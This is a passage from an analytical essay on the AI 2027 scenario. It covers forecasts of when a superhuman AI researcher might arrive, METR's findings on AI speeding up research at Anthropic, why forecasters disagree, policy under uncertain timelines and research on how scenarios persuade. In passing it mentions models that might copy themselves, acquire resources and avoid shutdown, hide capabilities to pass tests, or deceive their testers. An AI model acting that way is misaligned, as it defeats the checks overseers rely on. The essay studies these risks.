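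METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised a report with the company's own analysis. Anthropic had an interest in looking successful because it was about to sell shares to the public. But METR accepts no payment for its work and thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

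### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone substantially and deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029.

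They inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up overall AI progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7. The number is larger than it may seem, because it applies to all AI progress, not just how fast employees work.

On this measure, Lifland and colleagues put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, they had compared many predictions and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The newer comparison covers only the speed-up from AI at one company, though *AI 2027* also follows the leading company rather than the whole industry.

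The result surprised them. Under their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026 was less than 4%. The surprise is a reason to doubt both the model and the new number. Someone might fully trust the 4% and think METR's report was eight times as likely if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 times as if it was lower. After reading the report, that person should put the chance of a speed-up that large at only 25%. Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate further because they didn't fully trust their model and had other evidence besides METR's report.

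They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
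| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several rely on what Anthropic or its staff report about their own work, and others use METR's estimate. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or if METR overestimated AI's share of it, several of these dates would move together. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can keep accelerating progress, a claim that critics of an intelligence explosion dispute.

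The February date assumes that the 1.7 is correct. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model's runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions came out slower. The forecast is sensitive to these two numbers, as a simple extrapolation shows. If AI's contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months and kept multiplying at that rate, progress would be almost ten times its old pace by November 2027. But at the low end of METR's range, total progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and AI's 80% share of the increase is 0.24. If AI's contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.24 in six months and continued at that rate, the speed-up would be only about 1.35 by November 2027. Both results are consistent with what METR published.

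Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent. They said the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They had not reached a firm conclusion about why their earlier model was wrong, so they couldn't be sure that the new one avoided the same mistake, which is a good reason to treat the new dates as provisional.

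### Reasons to expect later dates

Mowshowitz accepts most of METR's findings and was surprised only that so many people hadn't expected them. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for the speed-up. He still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%. He mentions that the estimates could be wrong, progress could meet bottlenecks, or companies could choose to stop. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore fairly small, since a person who gives SAR in 2027 a 40% chance and one who gives it 60% would both want governments to prepare for it.

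Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raises a more serious objection. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. In November he also cited the lengths of the tasks that AI handles at OpenAI and Google. Such tasks test research automation better than most benchmarks do, because they are the work that AI would have to speed up.

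According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy to check as on METR's tasks. On tasks taken at random from AI companies' own work, it is about a half to a third as long as on METR's. With a doubling time of four months, the gap between METR's tasks and the companies' work amounts to four to six months of progress. Redwood Research sees no sign that this gap is growing rapidly. If it stays constant, it makes forecasts based on METR's tasks only a few months too early.

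A flat trend would weaken the forecast much more than a constant gap, which a few more months would close. Naam and METR could still both be right. They looked at different companies, and AI could speed up a research team by doing the routine parts of the work while making little progress on the hardest parts, which would fit what Anthropic's staff told METR. In that case AI would really be speeding up research now, but extrapolating from that to SAR would be doubtful, since SAR has to do the hard parts too.

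Better tests might resolve the disagreement, but they are getting harder to design. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that public models' AI research abilities were advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Jurkovic, who worked on the 2025 timeline forecast, is now at METR and contributed to that update. METR and the *AI 2027* team are therefore not entirely independent sources, though this doesn't make METR's results wrong.

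Forecasters outside this group often give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, whose median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive by then. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, so their median year without the assumption would be later than 2050.

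The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. SAR has to excel only at AI research, so its arrival in 2027 wouldn't by itself contradict the experts. But TED-AI is close to the institute's definition, and the AI Futures Project gives it roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028, so definitions explain only part of the difference between the forecasts. The experts also answered before METR's report on Anthropic appeared. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

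Someone who expects AI to improve quickly on tasks with clear answers and slowly on everything else can still reasonably forecast 2050. Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. Many occupations also depend on work whose quality nobody can judge for months or years, so it is hard to train an AI to do that work or to test whether it can. The experts' median is weak evidence against SAR in 2027 and stronger evidence against AI mastering every profession soon afterwards.

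### What can be checked before 2028

*AI 2027* was too fast for 2025. Its team graded the scenario and found that events had moved at 65–75% of its pace. At the end of 2025, the team moved their median dates for full coding automation to 2029 and beyond. They now expect a more advanced milestone in 2027, so the claim that they have abandoned that year is out of date.

Outsiders can only partly check whether AI was speeding up research in late 2026 as much as *AI 2027* requires. They can see public models and benchmark scores, but they can't examine the unreleased models or most of METR's evidence. Anthropic's promised analysis could help, and comparable access to OpenAI and Google would help more, since it would show whether the acceleration extends beyond one company.

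AI 2027's first major milestone is a superhuman coder in March 2027. If the leading companies still depend on human software engineers that spring, that date was too early. A delay of a few months would fit the medians the team gave in August, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could still arrive later that year. The full model's median of February 2027 is also close, but events should happen later than the median forecast about half the time, so missing it would be only mild evidence against the rest of the forecast.

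AI 2027 dates the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to August 2027 and superintelligence to December 2027. Nobody can establish that either date is too early until it passes, although slow progress in the first half of the year would make both much less likely. The team's broader forecast of SAR at some point in 2027 could still come true until the end of December, and even then outsiders may not know whether a company has such a system.

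A deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast untested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow its improvement of AI. If companies did so and SAR failed to arrive in 2027, the team could fairly say that its condition had not been met. But the team would have to say in advance what counts as a substantial slowdown. Otherwise it could excuse any miss, even by blaming a two-year delay on a two-week pause at one company. A year-long halt across the industry could explain a delay that long.

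## What changes if the danger is far off

A person can believe that AI will probably cause a catastrophe one day and still see no reason to spend money on the problem this year. Most people feel that way about the death of the Sun. So even if the general argument is sound, what anyone should do now also depends on how far off the danger is and how long it would take to prepare for it.

### How far people disagree about time

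In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments and two were specialists. In an earlier tournament, all eleven had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the participants wrote forecasts, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic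 spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

The two groups' forecasts hardly moved. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics said. The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so it excluded a world in which AI ruled permanently over a billion healthy people.

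The two groups gave much more similar answers when the institute asked about a wider range of harms caused by AI over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Chance of such harm: concerned | Chance of such harm: sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
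| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the periods don't add up exactly to the total.

The thousand-year question covered a wider range of harms as well as a longer period, so these figures don't show that the sceptics expected the same catastrophe at a later date. The concerned group's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. For the wider range of harms by 2100, it was less than five times as high, but the gap was larger, at 27 points. Over a thousand years, it was 1.3 times as high, a gap of 10 points. Timing therefore explains a good deal of the disagreement about whether AI will do terrible harm, but less of the disagreement about extinction, which many sceptics thought very hard to bring about at all.

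The groups also disagreed little about when AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". The sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and a fair chance that society would build powerful AI and not use it widely. The 400-year gap is therefore mostly about what happens after AI overtakes people at most mental work, and the arrival of AGI in 2027 or 2037 wouldn't close it.

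In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found something similar by a very different method. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into premises, then compared the optimists with the pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about values or present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Only the first of those disagreements is about timing. The study is also limited by its sample, since podcast guests don't represent everyone who holds a view on AI risk.

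### What would have changed their minds

The 22 forecasters also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. The question they found that would best narrow the disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would have lowered their estimate of the risk from 25% to about 23% if it did not happen.

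Answering even this question would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5. Both sides thought the alarming result unlikely, so most of that change would come from the concerned person becoming less worried as years passed without it.

Other evidence would have changed only one group's estimates. If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed by 2030 that alignment had a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would have cut their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would have kept theirs the same. The sceptics cared more about evidence of AI seeking power in practice and of new technologies capable of killing everyone. Both groups would have learned most from seeing people they already trusted change their minds.

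The forecasters disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for the risk. Ten thought that a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

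All these figures come from the spring of 2023, long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face or METR examined the pace of research at Anthropic, and the same people might answer differently now. The groups were also small, and the institute had picked them because they disagreed. But people can disagree enormously about the probability and still want the same things done, which matters more for policy than the estimates do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same response from governments as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

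### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for leaving the problem alone. In a 2015 Splinter interview, *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might have that problem in a few hundred years, and people there might suffer badly, but the danger from AI was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that." In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that nobody had landed on Mars yet.

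Ng questioned whether early work on the problem would be useful. He didn't say that future people's suffering counts for less. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms from those of 2015. If he was right, someone studying the old algorithms might learn little about the dangers of the new ones, just as an engineer in 1900 would have had no idea how to protect the computers of 2000 from viruses.

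The people who eventually face the danger may also be better placed to deal with it. They'll know what the systems look like and have better tools. They may also be richer. Money that earns 3% a year above inflation grows more than fourfold in fifty years, so someone who saves it for later researchers could pay for far more work. The concerned forecasters, summarising the sceptics' view for Rosenberg and colleagues, wrote that people would see the dangers before they became critical and could deal with them then.

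Other problems are already here. Ng was more worried about machines displacing workers. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* argued that there was "plenty of time" to solve alignment, and that policymakers and researchers with limited resources should focus mostly on more urgent harms. It didn't recommend ignoring the distant danger, since work on misalignment in present systems might give useful clues.

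The argument from urgent harms is only as strong as its estimate of when the danger will arrive. Brookings relied on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. METR's findings at Anthropic in late 2026 make that claim much harder to maintain. Someone who still expects the danger in fifty years can use the same argument, but needs a different reason for that estimate.

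### The asteroid

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He imagines astronomers finding a large asteroid that will hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. Russell says the right time to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. With an asteroid, nobody could say in advance how long the solution would take.

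He also thinks Mars is the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. A closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Russell is right that distance alone is a poor reason to wait, but his asteroid example makes his case look stronger than it is. The astronomers in it know that the asteroid will hit, when it will hit, and roughly what would help, which is to push it off course. Sceptics about AI doubt that the danger exists. And if Ng is right that nobody can yet do useful work on the problem, starting early achieves nothing.

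Ng's claim was easier to believe in 2015 than it is now. Researchers can now study systems that deceive their testers and break out of their limits, and they can test ways to prevent this. No one knows whether these methods will work on superintelligence, but there is plainly work to do. Russell also proposed that people stop building AI that pursues a fixed objective.

Some preparation takes a long time even when people know what they want. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, but governments didn't sign the Montreal Protocol to control those gases until 1987. The treaty to ban all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has still not come into force. A treaty on AI would probably need ways of checking compliance that don't exist yet. Research can also be slow, and alignment is still unsolved eighteen years after Omohundro's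 paper.

### Three dates and three lengths of preparation

How much people gain by starting now depends on when AI becomes dangerous and how long preparation takes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that when AI becomes dangerous, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody has prepared and a 10% chance if people have fully prepared. Suppose also that half the preparation gives half the benefit. The table shows how many percentage points lower the risk is if people start preparing now instead of in ten years.

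| Full preparation takes | Danger in 3 years | Danger in 15 years | Danger in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 years | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 50 years | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If a danger is 15 years away and needs 20 years of preparation, people who start now finish three-quarters of the work, which brings the risk down to 12.5%. If they wait ten years, they finish only a quarter, and the risk is 17.5%, which is 5 percentage points higher.

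A distant danger can be a better reason to start preparing now than a near one. If preparation takes 20 years, starting now helps more against a danger 15 years away than against one 3 years away, because people can't get much done in 3 years. If preparation takes only 5 years, people who expect the danger in 15 years can safely wait.

Nobody knows how long preparation for superintelligence would take. If the three lengths are equally likely, averaging each column gives starting now a value of 2.7 points for a danger 3 years away, 2.3 for one 15 years away and 0.7 for one 50 years away. On these assumptions, moving the danger from 3 years away to 50 cuts the value of acting now by about three-quarters. The remaining 0.7 comes entirely from the chance that preparation will take 50 years.

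Better-placed successors could remove even that. If, from ten years' time, one year of work achieves as much as two years do now, then fifty years' worth of present work would take 25 years, and people who waited would finish well before the danger arrived. The bottom right figure in the table falls to zero, but the others stay the same. The argument about successors is therefore good when the danger is fifty years off, but doesn't help when the danger is so close that they would run out of time.

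The example also assumes that unfinished work is worth something, which may be true of a research programme but not of a treaty. If preparation helps only once it is complete, nothing in the table would help against a danger three years away, and people who expect danger that soon should look for measures they can finish in time.

The date is uncertain too. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that the danger comes in 3 years, a 20% chance that it comes in 15 and a 60% chance that it comes in 50. If preparation takes 20 years, starting now is worth nothing if the danger comes in 50 years, but it is worth 1.3 points on average because of the 40% chance that the danger comes sooner. Planning only for the most likely date would lead this person to wait, which would be a mistake unless the 1.3 points weren't worth the work. For the same reason, people who move their median date from 2030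 to 2035 shouldn't relax as much as they would if every possible date had moved back five years, if they still think an early date is quite possible.

### Policies that survive a change of date

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Although readers have treated the two works as opposites, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed what the two sides agreed on. Its co-authors included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen.

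Their long-range forecasts were very far apart. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. The medians of the three authors from *AI 2027* for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They nevertheless agreed on several policies:

- Researchers should keep working on alignment, which nobody has solved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
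- AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test the systems, and the law should protect whistleblowers better.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Governments should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

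Most of these policies are worth having under either forecast. An auditor who finds no sign of a coming takeover may still find a security hole or a false claim about a product. A government with its own experts will notice sooner if the danger is near, and the experts can say so if it is far off and prevent an expensive mistake. The policies also produce information about how near the danger is, which is one of the things people need to know before they do anything drastic.

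In November 2025, all the authors thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though those from *AI 2027* agreed "only barely". A year later, the *AI 2027* team gave roughly even odds that something very similar would arrive before 2028. The authors no longer shared a forecast, but none of the policies on their shared list had depended on it.

The agreement has limits. *AI 2027*'s authors think solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI, because they expect every other means of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is helpful but rely more on those other means. The two sides might therefore agree to fund alignment research but disagree completely about how much to spend. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written from the normal-technology side, has a section on why a middle ground between the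 two views is hard to find.

A policy can also make sense whether the danger is near or far off, yet fail if the danger takes another form. Kapoor and colleagues agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment would worry that this spread makes people dependent on AI, whether it takes five years or fifty.

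Stopping AI development now is much harder to justify without an early date for the danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. A pause immediately delays any good the technology would do. A six-month pause gives people a sixth more time to prepare if the danger is 3 years away, but only 1% more if it is 50 years away. The sceptical forecasters thought an enforced international pause of at least six months would reduce the risk by 2100 only from 0.10% to 0.09%.

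People who expect the danger in 15 years might want a pause eventually, but they would have little reason to want one now, because a six-month pause in year 14 would let researchers study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. For now, they should want the ability to pause later, which means working out how to verify that everyone has stopped and who has the authority to order a pause. But the case for pausing immediately doesn't require certainty about an early date. Someone who sees a 20% chance that the danger is 3 years away, and thinks the result would probably be extinction, could reasonably support a pause now despite its drawbacks.

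Long timelines also favour some measures, such as founding university departments and training new researchers. These make sense if there are twenty years to go, but a student who starts a six-year doctorate now would finish too late to prevent a disaster in three years. Since nobody knows the date, it makes sense for some people to work on what could help within three years and others on what will take twenty.

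Governments could also tie the costly measures to what AI can do rather than to a date. For instance, they could agree in advance to halt training if independent tests show that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. People who expect that result in 2027 and people who expect it in 2060 could then support the same law. But the law would work only if somebody ran the tests honestly and in time. METR could publish only part of what it learned at Anthropic, and a model might pass by hiding what it can do. Some people think the last safe moment to stop will come before any test gives a clear warning. They will still want to stop earlier, which means now, given the dates they expect.

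## How people judge detailed stories and general arguments

The race ending of *AI 2027* is one form of AI catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than AI catastrophe in general. In experiments, however, people often judge an event with an added plausible detail to be more likely than the event alone, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Readers may therefore believe a scenario more than they should while it is new. Researchers have hardly studied what happens to readers' belief in the general argument after the scenario fails to come true.

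### The invasion of Poland

The best-known evidence about scenarios comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

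The average estimate, a geometric mean that stops a few very high answers from dominating, was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The forecasters gave the more detailed event more than three times the probability, although it can't happen unless the simpler one does. They also gave a 0.22% probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. A group of 245 Canadian students gave 2.2% to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

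Tversky and Kahneman think the added detail makes the story seem more likely because it supplies a cause. It is easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than how likely both are, and the high answer to the easier question raises the estimate for both. A motive can have the same effect. Some students judged how likely it was that a man under police investigation had killed one of his employees. Others judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. On average, students ranked the murder higher when it came with the motive, even though the version without a motive covered murder for any reason.

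People are much more likely to judge two events together as more probable than one of them alone when the events seem linked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man having had a heart attack and a different man being over 55, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

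*AI 2027* is full of links like this, such as the one between China's theft of Agent-2 and OpenBrain's haste. These links make the plot easier to believe, although every added event makes it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they think that relying mainly on scenarios to judge probabilities can be highly misleading.

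### Objections to the fallacy

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of the question. Forecasters who were asked only about a break in diplomatic relations may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. Suppose an invasion had a 1% chance of happening and a 50% chance of causing a break if it did. The probability of both would then have been 0.5%, and a break, with or without an invasion, would have been at least as likely. On those numbers, the forecasters who read the detailed version were about right, and the others underestimated the chance of a break because they overlooked its most likely cause.

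The experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which answer was wrong. Similarly, if a reader becomes more worried after finishing *AI 2027*, we can't tell from that alone whether the plot misled her or showed her a route to disaster that she had overlooked.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether individuals make the error when they see both statements. They described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When they asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second option.

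They could have misread "Linda is a bank teller" as meaning that she isn't a feminist, though. A commenter on *Conjunction fallacy*, a LessWrong post by Yudkowsky, made a similar mistake with a puzzle about a man called Bill, reading one option as implying that he wasn't an accountant. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule this out by rewording the statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. In that version, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another group chose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10, 56% picked the worse bet. Misreading may therefore account for part of the original 85%, but probably not all of it.

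Training in statistics helps people avoid the error. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it when both statements appeared side by side. Expertise in the subject seems to help less. When doctors ranked the symptoms a patient was likely to have, they put an unlikely symptom below a combination that included it in 91% of the direct comparisons.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected more broadly that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, according to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The 1983 paper already contained good evidence for this. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made this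 error. That share fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

Scenario writers could apply this by asking readers to imagine 100 futures in which companies build superintelligence, then estimate how many end in catastrophe and how many of those catastrophes follow the scenario's plot. But most people read the story by itself, much as the second group in Istanbul did, and nothing prompts them to compare it with the general claim.

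Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make them in ordinary life. There is also no known close replication of the Istanbul study, though the students' answers about floods showed the same pattern. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that a plausible cause can raise the probability people assign to a combined event. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for a long scenario that readers choose to read and can argue with.

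### Imagining an event

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. The students became more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning. The first of the two experiments had 97 participants. Earlier studies had asked people to explain how an event might happen, which gave them a chain of causes. Carroll wanted to show that an event can seem more likely simply because it has become easier to imagine.

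Later research found similar effects for events in people's own lives. In experiments that Gregory and colleagues published in 1982, people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company offered it. The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in 1991 and suggested that a person who explains or imagines an outcome temporarily treats it as true and interprets the evidence in that light.

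The students in Carroll's experiment raised their estimate of the chance that Carter would win at all, not only that he would win in a particular way. If AI stories have the same effect, a reader who pictures the end of *AI 2027* may come to think that AI catastrophe in general is more likely. That increase might outlast 2027, because the reader can still picture the ending after its date has passed, or it might fade if the reader associates the ending too closely with a year that turned out to be wrong. Carroll's experiment doesn't show which would happen, because the election was going to be decided within weeks and there was no more general event that the students could go on expecting afterward.

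Imagination also affects both sides. Readers of the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* picture humanity flourishing, and AI companies' rosier promises encourage people to do the same.

### When stories persuade and when they don't

People who read a story usually move towards its point of view. *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda, cites meta-analyses (pooled results from many experiments) that found this effect on beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. But many of the experiments compared reading a story with receiving no message at all, so they don't show whether a story works better than a plain argument, which is what a campaigner choosing between the two needs to know.

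The design of a message affects how persuasive it is, but only slightly. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices between two kinds of persuasive message. They give the average advantage for each choice as a correlation, *r*, which is zero when both kinds work equally well, and estimate the range in which a new study's result would probably fall.

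| Comparison | Results combined | Average advantage (*r*) | Probable range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical evidence over stories as evidence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Story over other formats | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Vivid message over a plain one | 37 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| More evidence over less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

If half of all readers were persuaded, an *r* of 0.07 would mean that about 53% of those who read a story were persuaded, compared with 47% of those who read something else. The advantage for vivid messages is about twice as large. But every range in the last column except the one for extra evidence includes negative numbers, which means the other message might do better next time. Choosing a story is therefore an unreliable way to persuade people, while adding evidence nearly always helps. *AI 2027* came with several long forecasts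 as well as a plot, so readers who found it convincing may not have been convinced by the plot.

Whether stories or statistics persuade people more may depend on the circumstances. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes are more persuasive when emotional engagement is high, for example because a threat is severe, concerns health or affects the reader personally, and that statistics are more persuasive when engagement is low. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, a meta-analysis from 2025, fits this pattern. It reports that stories raise people's sense of environmental risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depends more on the conditions.

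Human extinction is as severe as a threat can be, which suggests that a story about it would be persuasive. But a story may be less effective because many people think of extinction as remote and impersonal. A near date and a plot about jobs and governments might make the threat feel more personal, but the effect would still be hard to predict. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at six circumstances in which stories did significantly better on average, and in all six a new study could still have favoured the other format.

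Frightening stories may have more influence than comforting ones. In the B-12 injection experiments in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, a negative anecdote led people to discount the statistics they were shown, while a positive anecdote added nothing to the statistics' effect. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) also found, in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, that people later recall stories more easily than statistics. A reader of *AI 2027* might therefore remember Agent-4 and the committee's vote long after forgetting the authors' warning that everything after 2026 was much less certain.

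The closest parallel to the question about AI comes from *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports a study of people who had seen the film. According to the abstract, viewers were significantly more concerned about climate change, at least in the short term, and many felt strongly motivated to act. They also had difficulty telling science from dramatised fiction. Yet they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had thought before seeing the film.

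Concern can therefore rise while belief falls. Perhaps the film looked so implausible that real extremes seemed implausible too, but it still reminded people that the climate mattered to them. This is a risk for anyone who uses an extreme AI story to support a general argument, because readers might reject part of the argument along with the plot, even before any of the story's dates have passed. But people don't have to believe a story's events to become more concerned about its subject. *AI 2027* also differs from the film in ways that could matter, since its authors presented it as a serious forecast and published their reasoning.

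### Experiments on belief in AI risk

No known experiment has tested how *AI 2027* or its video versions change people's beliefs. The closest evidence comes from studies of the general argument, stated dates and news headlines.

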